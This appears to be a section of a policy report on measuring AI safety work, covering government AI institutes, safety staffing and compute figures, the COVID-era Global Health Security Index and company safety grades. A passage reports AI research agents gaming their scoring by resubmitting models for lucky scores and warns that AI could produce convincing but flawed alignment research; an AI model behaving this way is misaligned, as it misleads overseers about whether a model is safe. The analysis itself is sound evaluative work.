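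The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". To support this claim, the government would need some account of what AI companies would have found and fixed without the institute. Evaluators try to build this kind of case with a method called contribution analysis.

The developers' own documents provide some evidence from outside the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a news analysis from July 2026, notes that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. This is better evidence than the institute's own count, because a company gains little by crediting an outsider with finding vulnerabilities in its product. But it doesn't show whether the company's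 staff would soon have found the same ones.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has no measure for AI catastrophes. Its AI Security Institute falls under the priority outcome "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who say they came across potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period. That share could fall even if the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack stayed the same.

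DSIT also treats a year without disasters as a sign of success, the mistake that OMB warned about. Its list of principal risks includes the collapse of a research university and long outages of public services. It reports that, overall, these risks did not materialise during the year, which it says "largely reflects the effective application of mitigations and governance".

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's, by one estimate, and it reports less about its performance.

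NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from May 2026, reports one output, more than 40 completed evaluations. The centre may have evaluated some models more than once, so we can't compare this figure with the UK's 30 models. NIST also claims that its agreements with developers help to drive voluntary improvements in their products, which would be an intermediate outcome, but it gives no example. The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its duties without a measure for any of them. NIST also convenes a consortium of about 280 organisations to advise on AI measurement, but has not published the group's goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

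Even the centre's outputs have become harder to see. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) goes too far in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, because NIST lists a notice about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on responding to incidents that carries the centre's new name. But if findings on American models stay private, members of Congress, like Wilson's coping manager, can judge neither the centre's work nor its results.

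The centre's findings may also have had little influence, and an evaluation improves safety only if someone acts on it. Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to the administration's decisions to restrict exports of Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6, even though its staff appear to have tested Mythos or Fable only days before the restrictions.

### What happens when careers depend on the numbers

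Ministers might respond by giving such institutes firm targets. The English health service tried this in the early 2000s. The government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based largely on a few targets, and managers of poorly rated services could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, many recorded times fell just under eight minutes and very few just over, a pattern that normal variation in traffic would not produce. Auditors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times to bring them under the limit. The share of emergency calls that services counted as life-threatening also varied, from less than a tenth to more than half. Hospitals had a target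 of four hours for emergency patients, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the related point later in the decade that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor.

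OMB requires a programme to demonstrate the link between its proxy and the disaster, but both laws imply that a link that was real when studied may disappear because the proxy has become a target. For example, while nothing depends on jailbreak time, a longer time probably means better safeguards. If the institute's budget depended on it, managers could lengthen it by assigning less experienced testers, and developers could do so by blocking the particular methods those testers prefer. A target for the number of models tested would give companies power over the institute, because any of them could lower its score by refusing access. The institute might then hesitate to publish findings that would annoy them.

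Some managers gamed the English targets, but a 2008 study by Carol Propper and colleagues found that long hospital waits fell more in England than in Scotland, which had no comparable regime at the time. Targets can improve a service even when some managers cheat, provided that the measure stays close to what patients want. Patients benefit directly from a shorter wait, but a longer jailbreak time is valuable only if it makes an attack less likely.

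### Did PART change anything?

PART put milder pressure on managers. Gilmour found evidence that its ratings affected the president's budget proposals, but little evidence that they had changed how managers ran their programmes, although he thought it was too early to expect much change. In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu analysed surveys of federal managers after PART had ended. Managers who had been more involved in GPRA or PART were generally no more likely to use performance information in their decisions, except to refine their performance measures.

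The ratings may also have reflected skill at filling in the questionnaire. Average scores differed greatly between departments, and Gilmour was almost certain that part of the difference came from how each department handled the assessment. Drawing on interviews about 25 programmes, most of which had raised their ratings, he advised agencies not to give PART to the intern, to provide ample documentation and, where it would help, to renegotiate what counted as the programme. These steps might raise a programme's rating, but they seem unlikely to make anybody safer.

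One reply from defenders of measurement is to use many measures, so that if a manager games one, the others will reveal it. This works best when gaming one measure makes another look worse. For example, if an institute reported both how many vulnerabilities it found and what share of them the developer had fixed when it tested again, it would gain little by adding trivial ones to the list.

Another safeguard is auditing, which exposed the altered ambulance times. Bevan and Hood also suggested making the government's methods of assessing performance less predictable, so that managers could not aim at a known threshold. An AI institute's auditors could do this by repeating a sample of its tests with different testers and with prompts that neither the institute nor the developer had seen.

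Other defenders would use measures for learning and attach no rewards to them. The compensation office learned something valuable from choosing its measure, although it kept missing its targets. But GPRA was supposed to work this way across the whole government, and few people wanted to read the reports it produced in its first decade. Removing strong incentives makes cheating less likely, but it may also leave the measures unused.

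The choice is harder for programmes against catastrophes than it was for the health service. An auditor could detect falsified hospital waiting times by asking patients how long they had waited, but in most years no attack would occur to reveal that an institute's proxies had stopped reflecting the danger. That is a reason to keep rewards weak and audits frequent, and to have somebody outside the institute check from time to time that each proxy still reflects the danger.

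## What do spending and staffing figures show?

Money, staff and computing power are the easiest part of the results chain to count. An auditor can check an institute's payroll and bills, though she may struggle to tell whether its tests still reflect the danger. But the published figures for AI safety are rough, and some are little better than guesses.

### Staff and money outside the companies

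The field is usually estimated to have about 1,100 full-time staff. That figure comes from a researcher who in September 2025 listed every AI safety organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. His estimates total 620 people in technical work and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-compiled reference page, still gave much the same totals in January 2026.

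In 2022 the same researcher had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, so the field seems to have nearly tripled in three years. Some of that growth probably reflects better counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 of the 489 people on the non-technical list, so either they tripled in size or the earlier estimate missed most of their staff. The newer lists have errors too. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, although one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But the lists also leave out academics who do safety research without calling it that, and probably many Chinese institutes.

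The funding figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki puts funding for the whole field, including philanthropy, at $150 million to $400 million a year. Spread over 1,100 people, that is between $136,000 and $364,000 each, which is believable. But the same page puts funding for capabilities work at 10,000 times as much. That would be $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, roughly what the world spends on all research, so the ratio can't be right.

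Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American centre in 2024. If its budget is still about that size and is an eighth of the UK institute's, as estimated, the UK institute has about $80 million a year. The 2025 staff lists give a similar ratio, with 75 people at the UK institute and 10 at the American centre. The UK count is now too low, since the government reports more than 100 technical staff alone.

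### What the companies disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do not publish how many of their staff work on safety. They also declined to tell Bloomberg columnist Olson, so for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent.

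Glass.ai counted safety staff broadly, including people with vague job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that pay for bug reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so a count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number. xAI did not reply.

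Anthropic has since published a figure for computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. The share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

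EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets the 12 percent differently, as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. In that case, the figure would not measure safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with Reuters, which makes Reuters' interpretation more likely. It also reports Anthropic's caveat that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

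The 6 percent figure covers one week at one company and is hard to turn into an amount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing power they use for the main stage of training.

### Why the totals differ

The September 2025 count gave Anthropic 40 safety staff, and Glass.ai found 119 six months later. The company was growing, but the definitions also differ. The earlier count took in only teams that work full time on technical safety or on understanding models' inner workings. Glass.ai included anyone whose job was to make AI safe for people to use, from security staff to those who try to stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions. Putting its figure for the four companies into the 2025 lists changes the size of the whole field:

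| | Dedicated safety and policy teams | Glass.ai's wider definition for the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 105 | 373 |
| Everyone else | 1,004 | 1,004 |
| Total | 1,109 | 1,377 |

The second total is 24 percent higher, although the figures for everyone else are the same. Another weakness of the first total is that its author estimated the companies' safety staff partly from the research they published, so using his figures to test whether more staff produce more research would be circular.

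Safety research that also raises capabilities is harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. When computing power served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, which is why it called its 6 percent figure for safety conservative. Suppose such work took another 10 percent. Splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 16 percent, without any change in the research itself.

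Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, as in their example. But if they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

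The trend also depends on whether one reports the number of safety staff or their ratio to capabilities staff. By the 2025 count, technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year, while Longterm Wiki puts growth in capabilities work at 30 to 40 percent. If both trends lasted five years, with capabilities growing at 35 percent, safety staff would multiply by 2.6 and capabilities staff by 4.5, so the ratio of safety to capabilities staff would fall by about 42 percent. The ratio matters more if every new model needs its own testing and repairs, but the absolute number matters more if safety is a fixed problem that only has to be solved once.

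### Does more money buy more research?

Some new funding replaces money that a team would have received anyway. If a government gives $10 million to a team that a foundation had planned to support with $6 million, and the foundation withdraws, the team has only $4 million more than it would have had. The field gains the full $10 million only if the foundation spends its $6 million on other safety work, and the grant announcement would not show whether it did.

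More staff may not mean much more research either. Fellowships, the short training programmes through which many people enter the field, are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the entire workforce counted in 2025. Many of these graduates are junior and need supervision from experienced researchers, who are scarce. Only a few dozen people worldwide choose which AI safety projects to fund. Another million dollars for fellowships could therefore increase headcount much faster than it increases good research.

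Small teams sometimes achieve a great deal. Olson treats it as a sign of neglect that one person wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document on how its models should behave. But she also notes that a core team of about a dozen at DeepMind did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. If so few people could do that, the size of a safety team is a poor guide to what it will find. Progress may be slow for years and then jump when somebody finds a method that others can copy easily.

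Comparing companies' inputs with their outputs would help, but the outputs are hard to count too. *How much of ai labs research is safety*, an online analysis, used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the results don't support a confident ranking. It is also hard to judge the quality of research from its title.

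### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. News reports often shortened this to 20 percent of its computing power, which is a much larger promise for a company that is growing fast. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the original 20 percent would be 2 percent of the total.

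Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left, according to Mint. When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it the promised share. Without published accounts of how much the team used, outsiders had to rely on such reports.

Failure to deliver the computing power would be good evidence about a company's priorities, though delivering it would not have shown that alignment research was succeeding. Such a failure would have been easy to prove if the promise had specified how much computing power the team should get each quarter, which work counted, and who would check. Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as its safety share, so they could check a future promise of this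 kind.

### When AI does the research

Headcount becomes a weaker measure as AI takes over research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and proposed training methods. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the model's results on three to five public tests, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each test was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one it closed, so raising a result from 40 to 70 out of 100 scored 50%. A method had to improve the model's result on every test or it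 scored zero overall, and the experimenters rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Each of the ten faults had one further test that the agents never saw. Their leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better than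 these 28.

Agents still cost far less than human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the chips they used to train the models, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. A laboratory that replaced half its safety researchers with agents might do more safety research than before, but a count like Glass.ai's would show a 50 percent cut in safety staff.

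Counting agents or their papers would not solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so AI could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe an unsafe model was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults for which good tests already existed. They still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too rare or too new to have a test, and the failures that cause a catastrophe may well be of that kind.

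Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Four of them track inputs:

| Input | Why they would track it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI suggests automation, and time spent checking is a form of oversight | New company priorities |
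| Number of researchers by team, and how widely their performance varies | Fewer researchers may mean more automation, and fewer people to check the work | Funding and the job market |
| Computing power by activity | Heavier use of AI inside the company, relative to use by customers, suggests automation | More efficient software, or customer demand |
| Computing power as a percentage of research spending | The percentage should rise as AI does work that people used to do | Bigger training runs, or the price of chips |

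They want companies to combine these measures, because each can be misleading on its own. Headcount might even rise as automation advances, if people become more valuable in the tasks that AI can't yet do. Splitting headcount by team would provide the safety figures that Olson couldn't get. For the most sensitive data, such as the use of computing power, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

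### Neglect, capacity and promises

Even rough figures are enough to show that the four companies assign a small minority of their people to safety. If Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff, the true share would still be only about 10 percent. This gives funders a reason to look for good safety projects that lack money, but not to assume that every safety project is good and underfunded.

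Staffing figures can also show that a safeguard can't work as its owner describes it. Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. If each case took a day to examine, the company would need ten full-time reviewers. With five, half the cases would go unexamined. Ten could examine every case properly, but an auditor would still have to check a sample of their decisions to see whether they caught anything.

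For a promise about inputs, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the input figures are themselves the best evidence.

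## Do preparedness scores predict outcomes?

Preventing a disaster takes more than staff and money, so rating bodies combine many indicators, from laboratories to written plans, into a single score. Usually nobody can compare such a score with the outcome, because the disaster has not happened. Pandemic preparedness is an exception, because three organisations published scores for 195 countries in October 2019, only months before the COVID-19 pandemic.

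### The best-prepared countries reported more deaths

The scores are known as the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, produced them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research arm of the Economist Group. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, a 2021 paper by Rose, Paterra and colleagues at the same organisations, describes the method and a first test of it. Analysts used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country, sorted into six categories. Three cover how well a country can prevent outbreaks, detect and report them, and respond quickly. The others cover its health system, whether it follows international norms, and its wider "risk environment".

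Many of the questions are about whether a country has something, such as an emergency plan or laboratories that can detect dangerous diseases. These are inputs and outputs in a results chain. The risk environment category instead covers government effectiveness, inequality and public trust. Scores run from 0 to 100. The United States came first, although the makers concluded that no country was ready for a pandemic.

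*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared Global Health Security Index scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was weak, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and countries with better scores reported more deaths, not fewer. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed, was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.37.

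The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and reported death rate was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report lower death rates, as one would hope.

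The American case did the most to discredit the scores. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, points out that the United States ranked first but had a COVID-19 death rate more than twice the global average, while lower-ranked countries such as Ethiopia and Vietnam fared better. But the comparison with Ethiopia depends heavily on what share of its deaths each country recorded.

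### How better counting can reverse a correlation

*Ascertainment bias* is distortion that arises when some parties detect and report harm better than others. It is a particular problem for preparedness scores because countries earn points for the same laboratories and record-keeping that they later use to detect and count their deaths.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) measured how completely countries reported COVID-19 deaths by dividing each country's reported deaths by its estimated total up to the end of 2021. High-income countries had reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. At a given level of income, a 10 percent higher GHS score was associated with 11 percent higher completeness.

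Suppose COVID-19 kills 200 people per 100,000 in a country that records 9 percent of these deaths, and 100 per 100,000 in a country that records 75 percent. The official figures will be 18 and 75 per 100,000, so the second country's death rate will appear to be about four times the first's when it is actually half.

Age also distorts the comparison. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues removed the two distortions one after the other. The table gives their results for the first 300 days of each country's outbreak, with income held constant.

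| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate for a 10% higher GHS score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated total COVID-19 deaths | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

Each correction moves the estimate by about ten percentage points. Together, they make higher scores appear to be associated with fewer deaths rather than more. The intervals are wide, and the last one only just reaches zero. The adjusted result was clearer at 100 days, when the death rate was 16 percent lower (interval 5 to 25 percent).

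### The study of 183 countries

The best-known defence of the index came a year earlier. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used *excess deaths* instead of reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths are the number of people who died of any cause in 2020 and 2021 minus the number expected in normal years. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, and covered 183 countries.

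To adjust for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as American death rates would predict for a population with its age distribution. The average ratio was 1.79. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between GHS score and excess deaths was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. With income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a score ten points higher would go with a reduction equal to about a quarter of the average ratio.

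Even after the adjustment, the United States had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries, despite having the top score. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to a fragmented response, in which states followed different strategies and early rules delayed testing.

Their result depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. When they repeated the analysis with figures from WHO and *The Economist*, the relation disappeared, and only the risk environment category still predicted fewer deaths. They argue that these two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which may have reintroduced some of the ascertainment bias.

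However, there are reasons to distrust the IHME figures as well. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a comparison from July 2026, found that they were the highest of four sets of estimates for nine of ten countries, and up to ten times the others for Denmark. It recommended treating them as an outlier. Many countries also lack the records that could show which model is right. *An Ecological Study on the Mortality Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) notes that excess death estimates are based on registered deaths in only 97 of its 174 countries. For the other 77, including India, China and nearly all the least developed countries, modellers had to estimate the baseline. If they used national characteristics that also raise a GHS score, part of the relation between scores and excess deaths would come from the model.

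Three of the eight people who wrote the 2023 study also had a stake in its result, because they worked at NTI, which helped produce the index. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the study includes the analyses that went against it, but it is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

### Islands and rich countries

*The Global Health Security Index*, a study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson published in December 2025, separates islands from other places because an island can close its borders and keep a virus out even if its hospitals and laboratories are weak. It compares scores from 2019, which the pandemic could not have influenced, with age-adjusted excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, controlling for income and corruption.

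The index predicted excess deaths fairly well outside islands. In a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher would be associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Score, income and corruption together accounted for 48 percent of the variation in excess deaths among 128 non-island jurisdictions. Among 47 islands, the score did not predict deaths, but islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere. Being an island was the most useful protection in this pandemic, and the index barely measured it. The confirmation is only partly independent because the death figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates.

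*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It measures how far deaths in each year exceeded the pre-pandemic trend. This avoids estimating unregistered deaths, but it leaves out most poor countries.

Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the expected relation does not depend on IHME's model. The relation faded from 2022. Jang and colleagues then looked separately at advanced and emerging economies. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, and the emerging economies had considerably more excess deaths. Within each group, the relation between score and deaths was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. On this evidence, the score mainly distinguishes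 rich countries from poorer ones, which is easier to do with income data.

Splitting the countries by economic group may make the index look worse than it is. Each group has fewer countries and a narrower range of scores than the full sample, so a real but modest relation would be harder to detect. Jang and colleagues have shown that the relation in the full sample partly reflects differences between economic groups, but preparedness may still matter within them.

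Income was already the main point of dispute over the favourable studies. In 2024 the health economist Joseph Dieleman and colleagues objected in *BMJ Global Health* that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income, and the 2023 study's team published a reply. The objection matters because wealth can raise a country's score and also save lives in ways unrelated to the capacities in the index, for instance by getting it vaccines sooner. The form of the adjustment can also affect the result. An extra $1,000 per person makes far more difference in a country with an income of $1,000 per person than in one with $60,000. Boyd and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of income, which treats each doubling as an equal step, while the 2023 study describes its control simply as GDP per capita.

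### Is prediction the right test?

Some defenders of the index think it shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts outcomes. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, accept that predicting outcomes is a common way to check a measure. For example, if a hospital follows its infection rules, fewer of its surgical patients should die. But they argue that preparedness measures exist to find gaps, so that governments know what to build and donors know what to fund. The capacities being measured are necessary for a good response but not sufficient. A country also needs leaders who use them and a public that trusts its institutions, and countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders.

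Rose and colleagues compare the index to a fire inspection. An inspector can check that a building has working alarms, which are worth having, and holds evacuation drills, but can't check whether people will leave when an alarm sounds.

This is a reasonable account of what a checklist can do, but it limits what anyone can claim for the total score. A missing laboratory is a gap whatever the country's overall score. A government learns little about its risk from scoring 70 rather than 60 if the extra points come from capacities that its leaders may never use. Defenders of the index can't dismiss unfavourable correlations by saying it was never meant to predict deaths, then cite favourable ones as proof that preparation works. Ledesma and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they concluded from a correlation that efforts to prepare "are effective in reducing mortality".

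Such coefficients can be misleading. In Rose and colleagues' model of 128 countries at 100 days, countries that scored higher for rehearsing their response plans had more excess deaths, probably because they differed from other countries in ways the model missed. Indicators linked to fewer deaths call for the same caution, particularly because the team chose which indicators to keep partly by how well they fitted the deaths.

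Risk environment, the category least like preparedness, predicts outcomes best. In the 2023 study its correlation was −0.59, against −0.25 for detection and −0.29 for health systems. The strongest evidence for the index is therefore that well-governed, cohesive countries lost fewer people. A health minister with $10 million to spend would learn little from it about whether to buy laboratories or train epidemiologists.

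### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies roughly as the GHS Index scored countries. For its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains. In the 2025 editions, the six domains were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the reviewers used them to assign letter grades. In July 2025, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got higher than a D for existential safety.

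Most of what the reviewers grade lies early in the results chain:

| Indicator | Place in the results chain | What a good grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Support for outside safety research | Input | Whether the research finds anything useful |
| A published safety framework | Output | Whether managers follow it under pressure |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Output | Whether a bad result stops a release |
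| A policy that protects whistleblowers | Output | Whether employees dare to use it |
| A model's results on public safety tests | Proxy for an intermediate outcome | Whether the model behaves as well in real use |

None of these is an outcome. The institute had no outcomes to measure, because no AI catastrophe has occurred in which the companies could have done better or worse. But an overall grade combines a company's spending, its paperwork and its models' behaviour, and a reader who sees only the letter can't tell which of them explains the grade.

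Companies use safety frameworks to state which capabilities they consider too dangerous to release without safeguards, and what they will do when a model reaches them. In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for the frameworks of twelve companies, based on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

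That last figure shows that companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. It also shows how far drafting alone could raise a score, since a competent lawyer could copy the best passages from twelve documents in a few weeks without changing how anybody tests a model. Some of the missing passages would still be valuable. For example, nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, which would at least let outsiders check a company's conduct against its own threshold.

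### When companies weaken their promises

The Summer 2026 index reported that leading companies had weakened earlier commitments. In an older example, OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause lets OpenAI reconsider its safeguards when rivals neglect theirs, which is when a promise of safeguards is most valuable.

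Weakening a promise removes a safeguard if the company's directors would have kept it even when that hurt the business, but only makes the document more accurate if they would have broken it anyway. A reviewer can't observe what they would have done, so she can count the change as a worse output and as a warning about the company's priorities, but not as a measured increase in danger.

Grading companies on broken or weakened promises can also favour those that never made any. Suppose one company promises to pause under certain conditions and later withdraws the promise, while another has never mentioned pausing. Both now have the same policy, but only the first will make the news for abandoning a commitment. Reviewers can avoid this by grading each company's current policy and reporting separately whether it has become stronger or weaker.

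Companies dispute their grades too. Mistral, a French developer, objected to the Summer 2026 index. When countries disputed the GHS Index, researchers could eventually compare it with deaths, however imperfectly, but there is no such evidence for disputes over companies' safety grades.

### What it would take to test a company's score

Researchers cannot yet test whether preparedness scores predict catastrophes, because none of the nine companies has caused one, whatever its grade. They would have to use a milder harm that occurs more often, such as serious security breaches by AI agents, and argue that it tracks the risk of a catastrophe.

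They would also have to finalize the scores before counting the harm. Otherwise, reviewers who had read about a company's breaches might lower its grade, and the grade would then appear to predict breaches that had influenced it. Boyd and colleagues chose the 2019 edition of the GHS Index for this reason.

The incident count would need to be divided by the number of agent runs. If a company with a good grade had ten serious incidents in a billion runs, and one with a bad grade had two in 20 million, the first would have five times as many incidents but the second would have ten times the rate. Companies don't publish agent runs in a form that would allow this calculation for all nine. Runs also differ in how dangerous they are, because an agent that books flights has fewer chances to do harm than one that tests the security of computer networks.

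Ascertainment bias would probably be at least as bad as it was for COVID-19. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and a company that scores well for sharing information will publish more of what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by their own agents in 2026. If a third company reported none, its agents might have behaved better or its staff might not have looked. Epidemiologists could partly correct for poor reporting because many countries register deaths from all causes, but nobody keeps a comparable record of AI incidents that is independent of the companies. Outside investigators with the same access to every company's logs could create one.

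Capability would confound comparisons between AI companies, as income did for countries. The companies with the most advanced models can afford larger safety teams, which may raise their grades, but their models can also do more damage. A simple comparison could therefore make good safety practices look harmful, just as the early COVID-19 studies made preparedness look harmful. Researchers would need to compare companies with similarly capable models, and there may be only two or three such companies among the nine.

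Even with perfect data, nine companies are too few to show whether grades predict incident rates. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The age-adjusted correlation for the GHS Index was −0.39. If companies' grades and incident rates were truly correlated that strongly, researchers would need about 50 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and more if they also had to adjust for capability and exposure.

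Researchers could get a larger sample by treating each model release as a separate case, since the nine companies together release dozens of models a year. Releases from one company share staff, methods and habits, so 50 releases would carry less information than 50 companies. But this approach would allow a more useful comparison, between a company's releases before and after it adopted a practice such as outside testing. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the practice from everything else that changed between releases.

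## Do better evaluation results mean that models are safer?

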